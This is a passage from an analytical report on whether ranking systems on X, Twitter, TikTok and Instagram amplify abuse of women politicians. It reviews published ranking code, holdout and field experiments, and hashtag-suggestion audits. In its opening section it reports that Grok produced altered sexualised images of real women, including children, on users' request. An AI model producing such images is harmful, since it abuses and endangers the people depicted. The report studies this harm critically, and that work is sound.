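Replies demanding altered versions of a woman's photo could well have spread the photo further if replies raised a post's score. When X first published its ranking code, in 2023, an accompanying document gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a politician's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. If a like counts as 1, the photo scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.002, or about 0.10. If a crowd demanding altered versions leads the system to predict a 1% chance of a reply,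 the score roughly triples to 0.32, even though the chance of a like is unchanged. A reply that the post's author responded to counted for 150 likes, so a woman who told the crowd to stop could have raised the score further. It is unknown whether X used similar weights in January 2026.

### What X's published ranking code reveals

Besides generating images, Grok was becoming part of the system that ranks posts on X. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a study of AI-ranked feeds, cites reports that X was moving to a Grok-powered ranking system in October 2025 and that it began ranking the Following feed too in November. The Following feed, which shows posts from accounts a person has chosen, is the obvious comparison feed for an audit of X. If X was ranking it by late December, it no longer reliably showed what people would have seen without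 ranking.

X has published more of its code than most platforms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 release, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They began with the finished For You page and traced each decision backwards to whatever produced it, setting aside old code that nothing calls any more. In 13 places the trail ended at a model, list or setting that X had not released. Several of those gaps bear directly on the Grok images:

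| Question | What the 2025 code shows | What X left out |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reply reach people who don't follow its author? | Yes, with its score cut to about 56% by default | The settings in live use |
| Could the system remove sexual images from the feed? | Yes, a filter drops posts that Grok labels as adult content; it is off by default | Whether X had switched it on, and what Grok counts as adult |
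| Did replies push a post up? | The model predicts replies and other reactions, then weights them | The weights; all 30 stand at 0.0 in the published code |
| How long could a post stay in the main ranking? | 48 hours | Nothing |

The second row raises the possibility that, if the filter was on, Grok was screening its own images for recommendation. An image of a politician in a bikini might pass a test for adult content, since the same image would be unremarkable if it were real and she had posted it herself. The label depends on what the image contains, so it doesn't account for what makes the image abusive, which is how somebody made it and whom it shows.

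Bekavac and Mayer also found that the system counts taking a screenshot as a positive reaction, so it would count screenshots that a woman's friends took as evidence for the police. The weight given to screenshots is missing, along with others.

X may not have been running the 2025 code during the scandal. On 10 January 2026, while the scandal was under way, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days, and X released new code that month. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed every hand-written feature and most of its rules of thumb, and relied instead on a Grok-based model that learns from each user's past behaviour. The documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* describes two sources of posts: accounts the user follows and the rest of X. X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but the Grok-based model now makes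 the predictions.

The weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). That month Bier, by then X's former head of product, acknowledged that the system had once favoured replies and that angry replies had led people to see more rage-bait. He is quoted in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026). He said that a change in July, which gave far more weight to replies to friends' posts, had cut the amount of such material by a factor of ten. His comments support the suspicion that piling into a woman's replies could have spread her post, but he was discussing angry arguments and gave no figures for sexual images.

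Even complete code would not show whether X's feed amplified the images, because the feed also depends on the trained model, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. *What's missing* (2026), an inventory of the August code release, lists the live model's trained weights and the instructions given to X's AI content checkers among the things X withheld. Its author is anonymous, but both omissions match gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the earlier code.

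### The records that would answer the question

To measure amplification of the Grok images, X would have to release, to researchers if not to the public:

1. Every image that Grok's account posted between 24 December and 14 January, including deleted ones, with the request and the post above it.
2. Views and distinct viewers for each image, hour by hour, and the same for the original post.
3. The place where each view happened: the For You page, the Following feed, a thread, search, a profile or a link from outside X.
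4. Whether the viewer followed Grok, the person who made the request or the woman in the picture.
5. Total views of all posts in each of those places during the same hours.
6. The same figures for a comparison feed, such as any holdout group that X was running at the time.
7. The ranking weights, filter settings and label definitions in force each day.

The first three items would show how many people saw the images and how. The fifth turns those counts into prevalence, and the sixth gives an amplification ratio. The seventh could help explain that ratio and would benefit Bekavac and Mayer's audit most directly. X could supply most of this as totals, without naming any viewer.

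Deleted posts are the most urgent problem for an audit. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. Researchers who start now can still find some images, but they can't recover view counts from deleted posts. X may be the only holder of those counts, and it may not keep them indefinitely. Vergnolle notes that the European Commission was still investigating X over Grok in early December 2026, which gives the Commission a reason to request them.

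### Twenty-two million views of stolen faces

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a November 2026 report published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, does include a view count, but for a different set of fakes. It traces a network of 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers and used AI to change their voices and lip movements, so that they appeared to read political scripts, mostly about the trade war between Canada and the United States. The material is neither sexual nor aimed at women in politics. Between 7 August and 4 November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays.

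That is about 6,900 plays a video. If the three million Grok images CCDH counted had averaged eight views each, they would have been seen more times than all the network's videos. Nobody knows whether they were seen that often, because CCDH counted images and only the investigation of the network counted views.

About 18 million of the plays, or 82%, were on TikTok. The network's TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States. These made up most of the total, so the accounts had fewer than about 61,000 followers altogether. If only followers had watched, each would have had to play the network's videos about 300 times, and the average account had posted eleven videos. TikTok's ranked feed almost certainly supplied most of the audience.

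That alone doesn't amount to amplification, because nearly every video on TikTok reaches its audience through recommendations, and the ratio would again depend on the comparison feed. Steel's report contains no comparison feed and no total for TikTok views in Canada over those weeks. Even the network's biggest success, an invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump that drew 5.1 million of the views, might have spread as widely if TikTok had ordered videos differently.

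Posting more videos also raises total views. The network went from posting two videos a day to 108 in three months. If TikTok had given every video the same audience throughout, daily views would have risen 54-fold with no change in how the system treated them. An auditor who looked only at total views might blame the ranking for an increase caused by more posting.

TikTok's own labels would not have helped to find the videos, because they marked only 4% of those built on real creators' footage as AI-generated. Steel's team found the network by following repeated titles, captions and typing errors from one account to the next, which works when an operation reuses its scripts. That method would not have worked for the Grok images, since about 8,500 different people had requested the 20,000 that Bouchaud collected. But those images were easier to collect because one account had posted them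 all.

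## Randomised tests of the Twitter and X feed

When Twitter (renamed X in 2023) introduced engagement-based ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Twitter wanted a baseline for improving its ranking, and this gave it a comparison feed that the counts of Grok's images and Steel's count of stolen-face videos lacked. In 2020 Twitter researchers and outside academics used this holdout group to measure how much ranking helped politicians, and published the results in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021).

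### Twitter's holdout group

The team compared the holdout group with a random 4% of accounts on the ranked feed. On a typical day in mid-2020, about 1.9 million people in the holdout group and 7.4 million in the ranked group used Twitter. The ranked feed could include posts from accounts the user didn't follow, such as posts liked by someone they did follow. Some people in the ranked group turned ranking off for a while but were still counted as ranked, which would slightly shrink any difference between the groups.

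The politicians were national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, with 3,634 accounts between them. The team left out Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands because they had too few Twitter users, and the European Parliament because its members write in many languages for audiences in different countries. For each legislator, the team counted how many people in the legislator's own country saw their posts between 1 April and 15 August 2020. A person had seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

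For each day and each set of posts, such as all posts by one party's legislators, the formula was:

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4H + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the posts that day, and H is the same number for the holdout group. The 4 accounts for the ranked group being four times as large. The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero when nobody in the holdout group saw the posts, and otherwise have little effect.

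Suppose 60,000 people in the ranked group and 5,000 in the holdout group saw a party's posts. The ranked group is four times as large, so 5,000 people in the holdout group correspond to 20,000 in the ranked group. Ranking therefore tripled the party's reach, which is 200% by the formula. On Twitter's scale, 0% means a ratio of 1, 100% a ratio of 2 and −50% a ratio of 0.5.

The formula counts people rather than views, though, so somebody who saw a party's posts twenty times in a day counts once, the same as somebody who saw a single post. Ranking also kept people on Twitter longer, which gave them more chances to see almost anything. The percentage could rise for that reason alone, even if the party's share of all views stayed the same.

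### Results by party

Ranking increased the reach of every major party in the study, in some cases by more than 200%. Part of that gain must come from the choice of baseline, since only the ranked feed showed politicians' posts to many people who didn't follow them.

In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In the United Kingdom, Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. In Germany the difference was not significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

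The results for individual politicians look quite different. Ranking multiplied some politicians' reach by five and reduced that of others, and Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's party and how much he or she gained. This seems to contradict the party figures, but it doesn't, because politicians share audiences. Imagine four politicians who each reach 100 people in the time-ordered feed and 200 in the ranked one, with the groups scaled to equal size:

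| | Time-ordered feed | Ranked feed | Party's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Both reach the same 100 people | They reach 400 different people | 4 |
| Party B | They reach 200 different people | Both reach the same 200 people | 1 |

Each politician's ratio is 2, but the parties' ratios are 4 and 1. A figure for women politicians as a group could likewise rise or fall because their audiences overlapped more or less, even if the system treated each woman the same as before.

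### Nothing on gender, and little on abuse

Huszár and colleagues report no results by gender. They collected politicians' gender from the public database Wikidata, but used it only to check that their list of accounts didn't leave out too many women. Twitter had the data it needed to compare amplification for men and women. Outsiders can't easily do so, because the data the team offered to share give amplification by party and a separate list of accounts, with no figure for each politician.

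In November 2019 the team also wrote down hypotheses about whether ranking amplified abusive content and hate speech, and for a time it worked on those and on politics in parallel. In June 2020 it gave politics priority because better outside data were available. That is understandable, since a legislator's party is easy to look up, while identifying abuse requires judgement.

Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used a month of Twitter's records from November 2021 to study insults, targeted cursing and similar posts that were unpleasant but broke no rule. These posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in ranked feeds than in time-ordered feeds. But people with ranked feeds saw more posts overall, so they saw more abuse in total.

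With invented numbers, a person on the time-ordered feed might see 100 posts a day, ten of them abusive, while a person on the ranked feed sees 150, of which 13.5 on average are abusive. Exposure to abuse on the ranked feed is then 0.9 times that on the time-ordered feed per view, but 1.35 times per person. A company could correctly quote the first figure and a campaigner the second. The result this illustrates is probably the most relevant one from Twitter's experiments, but it covers abuse of anybody and by design excludes material that Twitter's rules prohibited, which would include most sexual deepfakes of a politician.

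### Do posts travel because people mock them?

Huszár and colleagues measured how much ranking helped each party but did not explain why. Within a week, Megan Brown, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker of New York University suggested a reason in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), published by the university's Center for Social Media and Politics. A ranking score does not account for why people react to a post, so it could spread conservatives' posts more if users mocked conservatives more.

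The researchers tested part of this with posts by members of the US Congress from 2021. They gave each post a score:

score = (quotes + replies − reposts) / (quotes + replies + reposts)

A quote shares a post with a comment added, and a plain repost usually signals approval. A post with 300 replies, 100 quotes and 100 reposts scores (400 − 100) / 500 = 0.6. Twitter users call such a post "ratioed", and people are often ridiculing it. Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, Democratic senators who regularly blocked their own party's proposals, had the two highest typical scores. The next 18 were all Republicans, and higher scores correlated with more conservative voting records.

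The explanation is plausible but unproven, as the researchers wrote. They had no access to the ranking system, so they couldn't show that mocked posts gained more reach. Their data came from the year after Twitter's and covered only the United States, while Twitter found the widest gap between parties in Canada. The score is crude because a politician's fans reply too. Brown told Salon, in *Twitter's algorithm amplifies conservatives. It might be the mockery they inspire* (2021), that ranking can amplify a post even when it draws many negative reactions.

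The objection matters more for women in politics than for the dispute about left and right. Suppose a minister's post would reach 10,000 people in a time-ordered feed but reaches 25,000 in the ranked one, partly because hundreds of people are jeering at it. If 4% of viewers open the replies, and the top reply is a fake sexual image of her, then 1,000 people see the fake instead of 400. Twitter's method would give her an amplification of 150%, which helps her in that more voters read her post, but also exposes more people to the abuse.

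Equal amplification of men and women wouldn't mean equal treatment. Guerin and Maharasingam-Shah found in *Public Figures, Public Rage* (2020) that women standing for Congress in the 2020 US election were more likely than men to receive abuse on Facebook and Twitter. If ranking doubled the reach of both a male and a female candidate, more people would see abuse under the woman's posts than under the man's.

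The NYU researchers thought that Twitter could rank heavily ratioed posts lower. That might calm political arguments, but it would give harassers a way to silence people, because a few hundred coordinated replies could bury a candidate's posts in the last week of a campaign. In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Étienne Brown (2026) argues that political equality depends on having a fair chance to reach an audience, which is a good reason not to protect a woman from abuse by hiding her posts. It would be better to rank the hostile replies lower and leave her post's ranking unchanged.

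### Anger and hostility in the 2023 feed

In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared its ranked and time-ordered feeds without depending on the company, unlike Twitter's own experiments. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the ranking system had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order. Each person's time-ordered posts served as the comparison for their ranked ones, so nobody had to switch feeds.

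The researchers give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average ranked post was angrier than about 68% of the time-ordered posts.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with time order |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger that the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
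| Anger that the reader felt, political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Ranking therefore showed people angrier and more hostile political posts than they would have seen from the accounts they followed, and they liked those posts less. The last row is evidence against the usual defence that a feed only gives people what they want.

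Milli and colleagues also reordered the twenty or so posts by what each person had said they wanted to see. That feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing people fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards their own party. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Ranking posts by what users say they want might therefore do little to protect a woman politician, since a man who enjoys seeing her humiliated could say he wants those posts.

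The study covers hostility between American political camps and doesn't measure misogyny. A fake picture posted with a laughing emoji might be rated neither angry nor partisan. The researchers checked participants' ratings against those of GPT-4, a language model, and got similar results, but GPT-4 read only the text, so it couldn't have recognised a fake image.

### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to examine which accounts gained visibility from ranking. Most of the 806 participants leaned left, so they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the time-ordered feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Posts from Joe Biden's official presidential account appeared in slightly fewer people's ranked feeds (68) than time-ordered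 feeds (74).

Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning accounts, as in Twitter's own study. But the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether an account posted agitating content, whether Musk replied to it or reposted it, and whether it was verified. This is consistent with the ranking favouring a style of posting rather than a party, but the analysis is correlational and can't prove it. A system that favours agitating posts would also still help one side if that side posted more of them.

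Accounts with the old blue tick, which Twitter had given to officials, news organisations and other public figures, lost visibility in the ranked feed. A woman minister's own posts could therefore have become harder to find while posts ridiculing her became easier to find, but the researchers didn't test this.

In August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues returned to the mockery question with better data in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American X users about their values, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts those users saw. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41. The correlation for replies was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), apparently because people reply to posts they disagree with.

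X has at times weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so its system could respond to an objection by showing the person similar posts, which could draw more objections. Epstein and colleagues say this mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions they analysed, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the 961 actions they report.

### Candidates in the 2022 midterms

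Most of this research covers periods outside elections, but Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) studied the 2022 US midterms in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. Before the election, they set up 20 test accounts and had each follow one Senate candidate, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Twice a day, the accounts automatically followed more users, choosing either those their friends had reposted or those Twitter suggested. Twitter restricted two accounts, leaving 18 to analyse.

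The ranked feed showed all groups of test accounts more posts by candidates than the time-ordered feed did. It also moved the mix of sources slightly to the right and showed right-leaning and neutral accounts more posts about false election rumours. The accounts that a test account followed influenced the political slant of its feed more than ranking did.

Candidates' greater visibility is the most relevant result because it means ranking was showing their posts to more people when harassers had most reason to attack them. The researchers didn't look at replies or compare women with men. The test accounts never liked, replied to or reposted anything, so Twitter's system could learn only from whom they followed. The experiment therefore couldn't show how the feed changes for someone who repeatedly engages with fakes.

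Two neighbours' feeds might be very different. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used feeds shared by volunteers and found that ranking amplified posts by far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left volunteers who followed them. For right-leaning accounts that the same volunteers followed, the estimate was −11%, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. If abuse works similarly, ranking could spread a fake of a left-wing woman among her opponents and hide it from her supporters. The average amplification ratio across users could then be close to 1, and her supporters would not know how many people had seen the fake.

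### Field experiments on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American X users to stay on either the ranked or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. They assigned people at random, and 4,965 completed the study. X had no part in it. Hundreds of participants also ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both feeds, which makes it possible to calculate approximate amplification ratios:

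| Type of post | Share of time-ordered feed | Share of ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political activists' accounts | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| News organisations' accounts | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |

Ranking cut news organisations' share of the feed by more than half. This deserves more attention than it has had in arguments about political bias, because news organisations are often the ones to report that an image is fake. An experiment by Wang and colleagues, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), also found less news in the ranked feed, although the remaining sources were less extreme and slightly more trustworthy.

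Participants who moved from the time-ordered to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on policy and current events. Moving the other way had no such effect. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people who later switched ranking off kept following such accounts. They can't rule out that people who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the study differed in some unmeasured way.

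Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank participants' X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025). A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week during the 2024 campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their feeds as they were, and 1,256 people completed the study.

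People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiment doesn't show whether X amplifies hostility, because every participant started from X's ranked feed and there was no time-ordered feed for comparison. Outsiders were nevertheless able to demote a kind of post without the company's help, with measurable effects on people.

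Moving hostile posts down didn't significantly reduce likes, reposts or time on X. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. The two experiments differ in length, in the posts they targeted and in whether people could still scroll down to them. The longer experiment suggests that a company may lose money by removing abuse from the feed, which would help explain why a system that maximises engagement keeps showing it.

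All the outside experiments are too small to measure synthetic harassment. Gauthier and colleagues captured 268,532 posts from each of the ranked and time-ordered feeds. If fakes of politicians got 60 of every million views in the ranked feed and 20 in the time-ordered feed, their sample would contain about 16 fakes from the ranked feed and five from the other. At those rates, Twitter's holdout group of nearly two million people a day would have seen thousands of fakes daily, so an experiment of that size could measure rare abuse.

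### What a holdout group misses

Ranking still affects a holdout group, even one of two million people. When someone on the ranked feed sees a fake and reposts it, their followers in the holdout group see it too. The comparison feed then includes some of the spread that ranking caused, which moves the amplification ratio towards 1. Huszár and colleagues expected their own figures to be underestimates for this reason.

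Ranking can change which accounts people follow, and so change their time-ordered feed too. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed would have found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their time-ordered feed than people who had never switched. If ranking introduces a man to an account that posts fakes, and he follows it, the fakes will appear in both of his feeds. An auditor who compared the two might find a ratio of 1 and conclude that ranking had no effect. This problem affected Twitter's holdout group less, because its members had never had a ranked home feed, but Twitter still suggested accounts for them to follow.

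The experiment also covered only the home feed. Both groups got personalised search results, trending topics and notifications, and Huszár and colleagues didn't count views there or on the pages where people read replies. Most requests for Grok's altered pictures came in replies, so Twitter's method would have counted views of many of the resulting images only when they also appeared in somebody's home feed.

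Ranking's effect on what people post is the hardest to measure. Nearly everyone's audience uses the ranked feed, so people learn to write what does well there, and the holdout group's feed draws on the same pool of posts. Milli and colleagues point out that the time-ordered feed may contain more angry posts for this reason. Suppose that without any ranking, one post in a thousand would be abuse of a politician. Ranking rewards such posts, so people write twice as many, and the time-ordered feed now contains two in a thousand while the ranked feed shows four. A holdout experiment would give a ratio of 2, although ranking had quadrupled the abuse.

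## Abusive hashtags suggested for women politicians on TikTok and Instagram

The experiments on Twitter and X covered the home feed, but platforms also recommend search terms when people type a politician's name into the search bar. In 2022 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and online abuse, examined these suggestions for women in US politics. Its audit seems to be the closest published test of whether platforms steer people towards abuse of women politicians, although its evidence that they do is weaker than it first looks.

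### Twelve names in two search bars

For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Simmons and Fourel (2022) chose 12 prominent women, seven Democrats and five Republicans. They worked in three steps:

1. Over 48 hours around 28 October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, they typed each woman's name into Instagram and TikTok and noted the first ten hashtags that each platform suggested.
2. They judged by hand whether each hashtag was abusive. Their definition was broad and covered threats, encouragement of violence, and anything meant to demean a woman for some part of her identity.
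3. They read or watched the first ten posts that the platform offered under every abusive hashtag.

| Woman | Position in October 2022 | Abusive, of ten on Instagram | Abusive, of ten on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Republican congresswoman | 8 | 4 |
| Elise Stefanik | Republican congresswoman | 7 | 1 |
| Nancy Pelosi | Democratic Speaker of the House | 6 | 2 |
| Lauren Boebert | Republican congresswoman | 5 | 5 |
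| Gretchen Whitmer | Democratic governor of Michigan | 5 | 3 |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican senator | 5 | 2 |
| Rashida Tlaib | Democratic congresswoman | 5 | 1 |
| Ilhan Omar | Democratic congresswoman | 4 | 1 |
| Rachel Levine | Assistant secretary for health | 3 | 2 |
| Liz Cheney | Republican congresswoman | 2 | 1 |
| Kamala Harris | Vice-president | 2 | 1 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Democratic congresswoman | 1 | 0 |

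Instagram suggested at least one abusive hashtag for every woman, and TikTok did so for everyone except Ocasio-Cortez. Of Instagram's 120 suggestions, 53 were abusive (44%), compared with 23 of TikTok's 120 (19%). These counts come from the study's lists of hashtags, but its text gives one fewer for Stefanik on Instagram.

Many of TikTok's suggestions were misspellings of the woman's name, which left less room for other hashtags, so its lower figure may have little to do with better moderation. For Tlaib, eight of the ten suggestions were her name or a variant of it, and one of those had six views.

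The number of abusive hashtags is also a poor guide to how people treated each woman. Greene had the most, but the posts under them mainly criticised her politics. Ocasio-Cortez had one, but more than three-quarters of the top posts under it were abusive. Levine is a transgender woman, and the first ten Instagram posts under a hashtag calling her a man were all transphobic.

Some of the posts were sexual and targeted women of both parties. On Instagram, Simmons and Fourel found sexual memes about Harris, Ocasio-Cortez and Blackburn. On TikTok, several people lip-synced to the same song with sexual lyrics about Pelosi. Other memes mixed sexual mockery with attacks on Tlaib's religion and body. Several posts appeared to break the platforms' rules, including Meta's ban on degrading sexualised images made with photo editing.

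The researchers mention doctored images but did not count AI-made ones separately. Image generators had only just become widely available in October 2022, so probably few of the images were AI-made. A fake posted under one of these hashtags today could reach the same searchers, but the audit can't show how often that happens.

### Did the platforms promote the abuse?

The best evidence of promotion is the order of the suggestions. A list of hashtags ranked by number of posts can serve as the comparison feed, and something other than popularity must have raised any hashtag that ranks higher in the real suggestions than in that list. On Instagram, the hashtag calling Levine a man had 25 posts and came third, ahead of #rachellevinephoto, which had 183. On TikTok, the same insult had 2,210 views and came ahead of a hashtag made from Levine's title and name, which had 302,900.

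The Instagram example is ambiguous because #rachellevinephoto may well belong to a photographer who shares Levine's name. Instagram also suggested #rachellevinephotography, which supports that reading. Ranking a hashtag about the politician above the photographer's might only reflect a prediction of which Rachel Levine the user meant.

Instagram evidently wasn't sorting the hashtags by popularity, but within these lists it doesn't seem to have favoured abuse. Eight of the 53 abusive hashtags ranked above an acceptable one that had more posts, and 13 of the 67 acceptable hashtags ranked above an abusive one that had more posts. For example, a hashtag accusing Omar of antisemitism had 893 posts but came ninth, below five acceptable hashtags with fewer posts.

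Using post counts as the baseline instead can exaggerate amplification. Abusive hashtags took 44% of the places on Instagram but had fewer than 2% of all the posts under the 120 hashtags. However, about 90% of the posts were under the women's plain names, and a list of ten different hashtags has to fill the other nine places with much smaller ones. More than half of the abusive hashtags had fewer than 30 posts.

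Simmons and Fourel write that abusive hashtags often appeared instead of more popular harmless ones, but they publish only the ten hashtags that each platform suggested. To learn whether the platforms favored abusive hashtags, an auditor would also need the ones they did not suggest.

Even a hashtag with 25 posts can have a large audience, because people can read the suggestion without tapping it. If 40,000 people type a candidate's name in a week and 1% of them tap an abusive hashtag, 400 people see the posts, but up to 40,000 see the insult. Public counts of posts and views leave out people who saw only the suggestion. The companies could count how often they display each suggestion, but the audit had no access to such data.

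### Users who game the suggestions

Harassers may have pushed these hashtags up the list themselves. Simmons told the news site The 19th, in remarks that ISD republished, that there was "a concerted effort" to use hashtags to make abuse of women candidates more visible. One Instagram account was responsible for all of the first ten posts under a hashtag calling Whitmer a tyrant. On Twitter, which the researchers also searched, one account posted the same abusive meme about Ocasio-Cortez 172 times in under 90 minutes.

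A later Finnish audit helps explain how so little activity can be enough to produce a suggestion. For *The TikTok Effect*, Knuutila and Havula (2024) collected TikTok's search suggestions for every Finnish candidate in the June 2024 European Parliament election and every member of Finland's parliament, men included. They collected them around the time of the election, using a device with no account or browsing history. The suggestions seemed to come from hashtags, usernames and video titles that loosely matched the search text. Some of the hashtags had only one to three posts.

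If a loose match is enough to trigger a suggestion, a handful of accounts could get an insult suggested alongside an opponent's name. *TikTok ‘promoted misogyny and negative stereotypes’ in run-up to EU elections* (Thomas, 2024) reports that Guillaume Kuster, co-founder of CheckFirst, which worked on the project, made the same point to Euronews. A TikTok spokesperson told Euronews that the company removes harmful searches.

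Loose matching also produces accidental suggestions. When the researchers typed the name of Eva Biaudet, a member of parliament, TikTok suggested a sex scene between Eva and Kristian, apparently characters in a Finnish soap opera. Knuutila and Havula call such links relatively random, but Thomas lists this one among the suggestions that objectified women politicians. Voters might not have known that it referred to a different Eva, so it could still have embarrassed Biaudet, but it isn't evidence that anyone was harassing her.

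Other suggestions were clearly about the politician. TikTok offered sexual phrases for Sanna Marin, a former prime minister, and Katri Kulmuni, a former leader of the Centre Party. Suggestions for male politicians were mostly accusations, such as "turncoat" for one member of the Finns Party. Knuutila and Havula give no totals by gender, so this pattern comes only from selected examples. It suggests that a comparison of women and men should record the type of abuse as well as the amount.

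Platforms can deal with this problem with little effort. Earlier research by the same group found that Google removed nearly all its search suggestions for candidates' names during Finland's presidential election.

### What the 2022 audit can't establish

The most serious gap is the lack of men for comparison. Many of the abusive hashtags said that a woman "sucks", was a traitor or belonged in prison, and people say such things about male politicians too. If 12 equally prominent men had received 50 abusive suggestions on Instagram, the women's 53 would mostly reflect the general nastiness of American politics, whereas a total of 20 for the men would be good evidence that the suggestions differ by gender. Political anger may explain part of the women's total, since 54% of Instagram's suggestions for the Republican women were abusive, against 37% for the others.

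The audit also covers only two days just before an election, when hostility was probably near its peak. Simmons and Fourel don't describe the accounts they searched from. Suggestions can vary with a user's history, so a committed opponent of a politician might see a different list from someone who had never searched for her.

The hand coding was somewhat inconsistent. The researchers counted a hashtag calling Tlaib an idiot as abusive but did not count the same insult to Blackburn, Boebert, Pelosi or Stefanik. They counted one calling Boebert "so dumb" as abusive on TikTok but acceptable on Instagram. Treating all such insults alike would put Instagram's total between 52 and 58, so these inconsistencies hardly affect the headline figure. The definition of abuse matters more, because a stricter one that left out political insults such as "traitor" would cut the total sharply.

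### Searching TikTok for slurs

In 2025 ISD published two studies of TikTok from a project on the 2024 European Parliament election. Only the first, a test of the search engine, concerns ranking. The second counted harmful comments under candidates' videos.

For *Recommending Hate*, Matlach, Castillo and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok for 12 racist and misogynistic slurs in July and August 2024. The slurs, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian, insult Black, Romani, and Arab or Muslim women. The researchers examined the first 25 results for each slur, 300 in all. They did not search for any politicians.

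Only ten of the 300 results contained the full slur anywhere in the video, its description, its hashtags, its sound or the top ten comments. Five of those were hateful, two criticised the slur and three were unrelated to it. But in 197 results, about two-thirds, the people on screen appeared to belong to the group that the slur insults. Many were ordinary users, so someone looking for hateful videos was likely to find people to abuse.

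The researchers sorted the other 290 results by how the text might have matched:

| Link between the slur and the video | Videos |
|---|---|
| Part of the phrase appeared | 118 |
| A related word, synonym or translation appeared | 82 |
| A word with similar spelling appeared | 28 |
| No visible link in the text | 62 |

One Hungarian search paired a word that some Romani people use for themselves with a sexist insult. TikTok returned videos by Romani creators, mainly women, who had used the first word but not the insult. A search for a German slur for Black women returned videos that mentioned Nigeria, presumably because the search engine treated the slur as a misspelling. In the 62 cases with no textual link, TikTok may have relied on internal tags for what the pictures showed, which outsiders can't see.

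Matlach and colleagues conclude that the search engine reproduces bias and may amplify it. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs a comparison with neutral searches, such as "Romani women", which might have returned many of the same videos. They ran no such searches. They also judged people's ethnicity by appearance.

In *The 'cost of doing politics'?*, ISD's summary of the whole project, Matlach and Drath go further and write that the content TikTok prioritised had a gendered dimension because the slurs were aimed at women. But the researchers chose the slurs, and all of them insulted women, so the finding partly results from the study's design.

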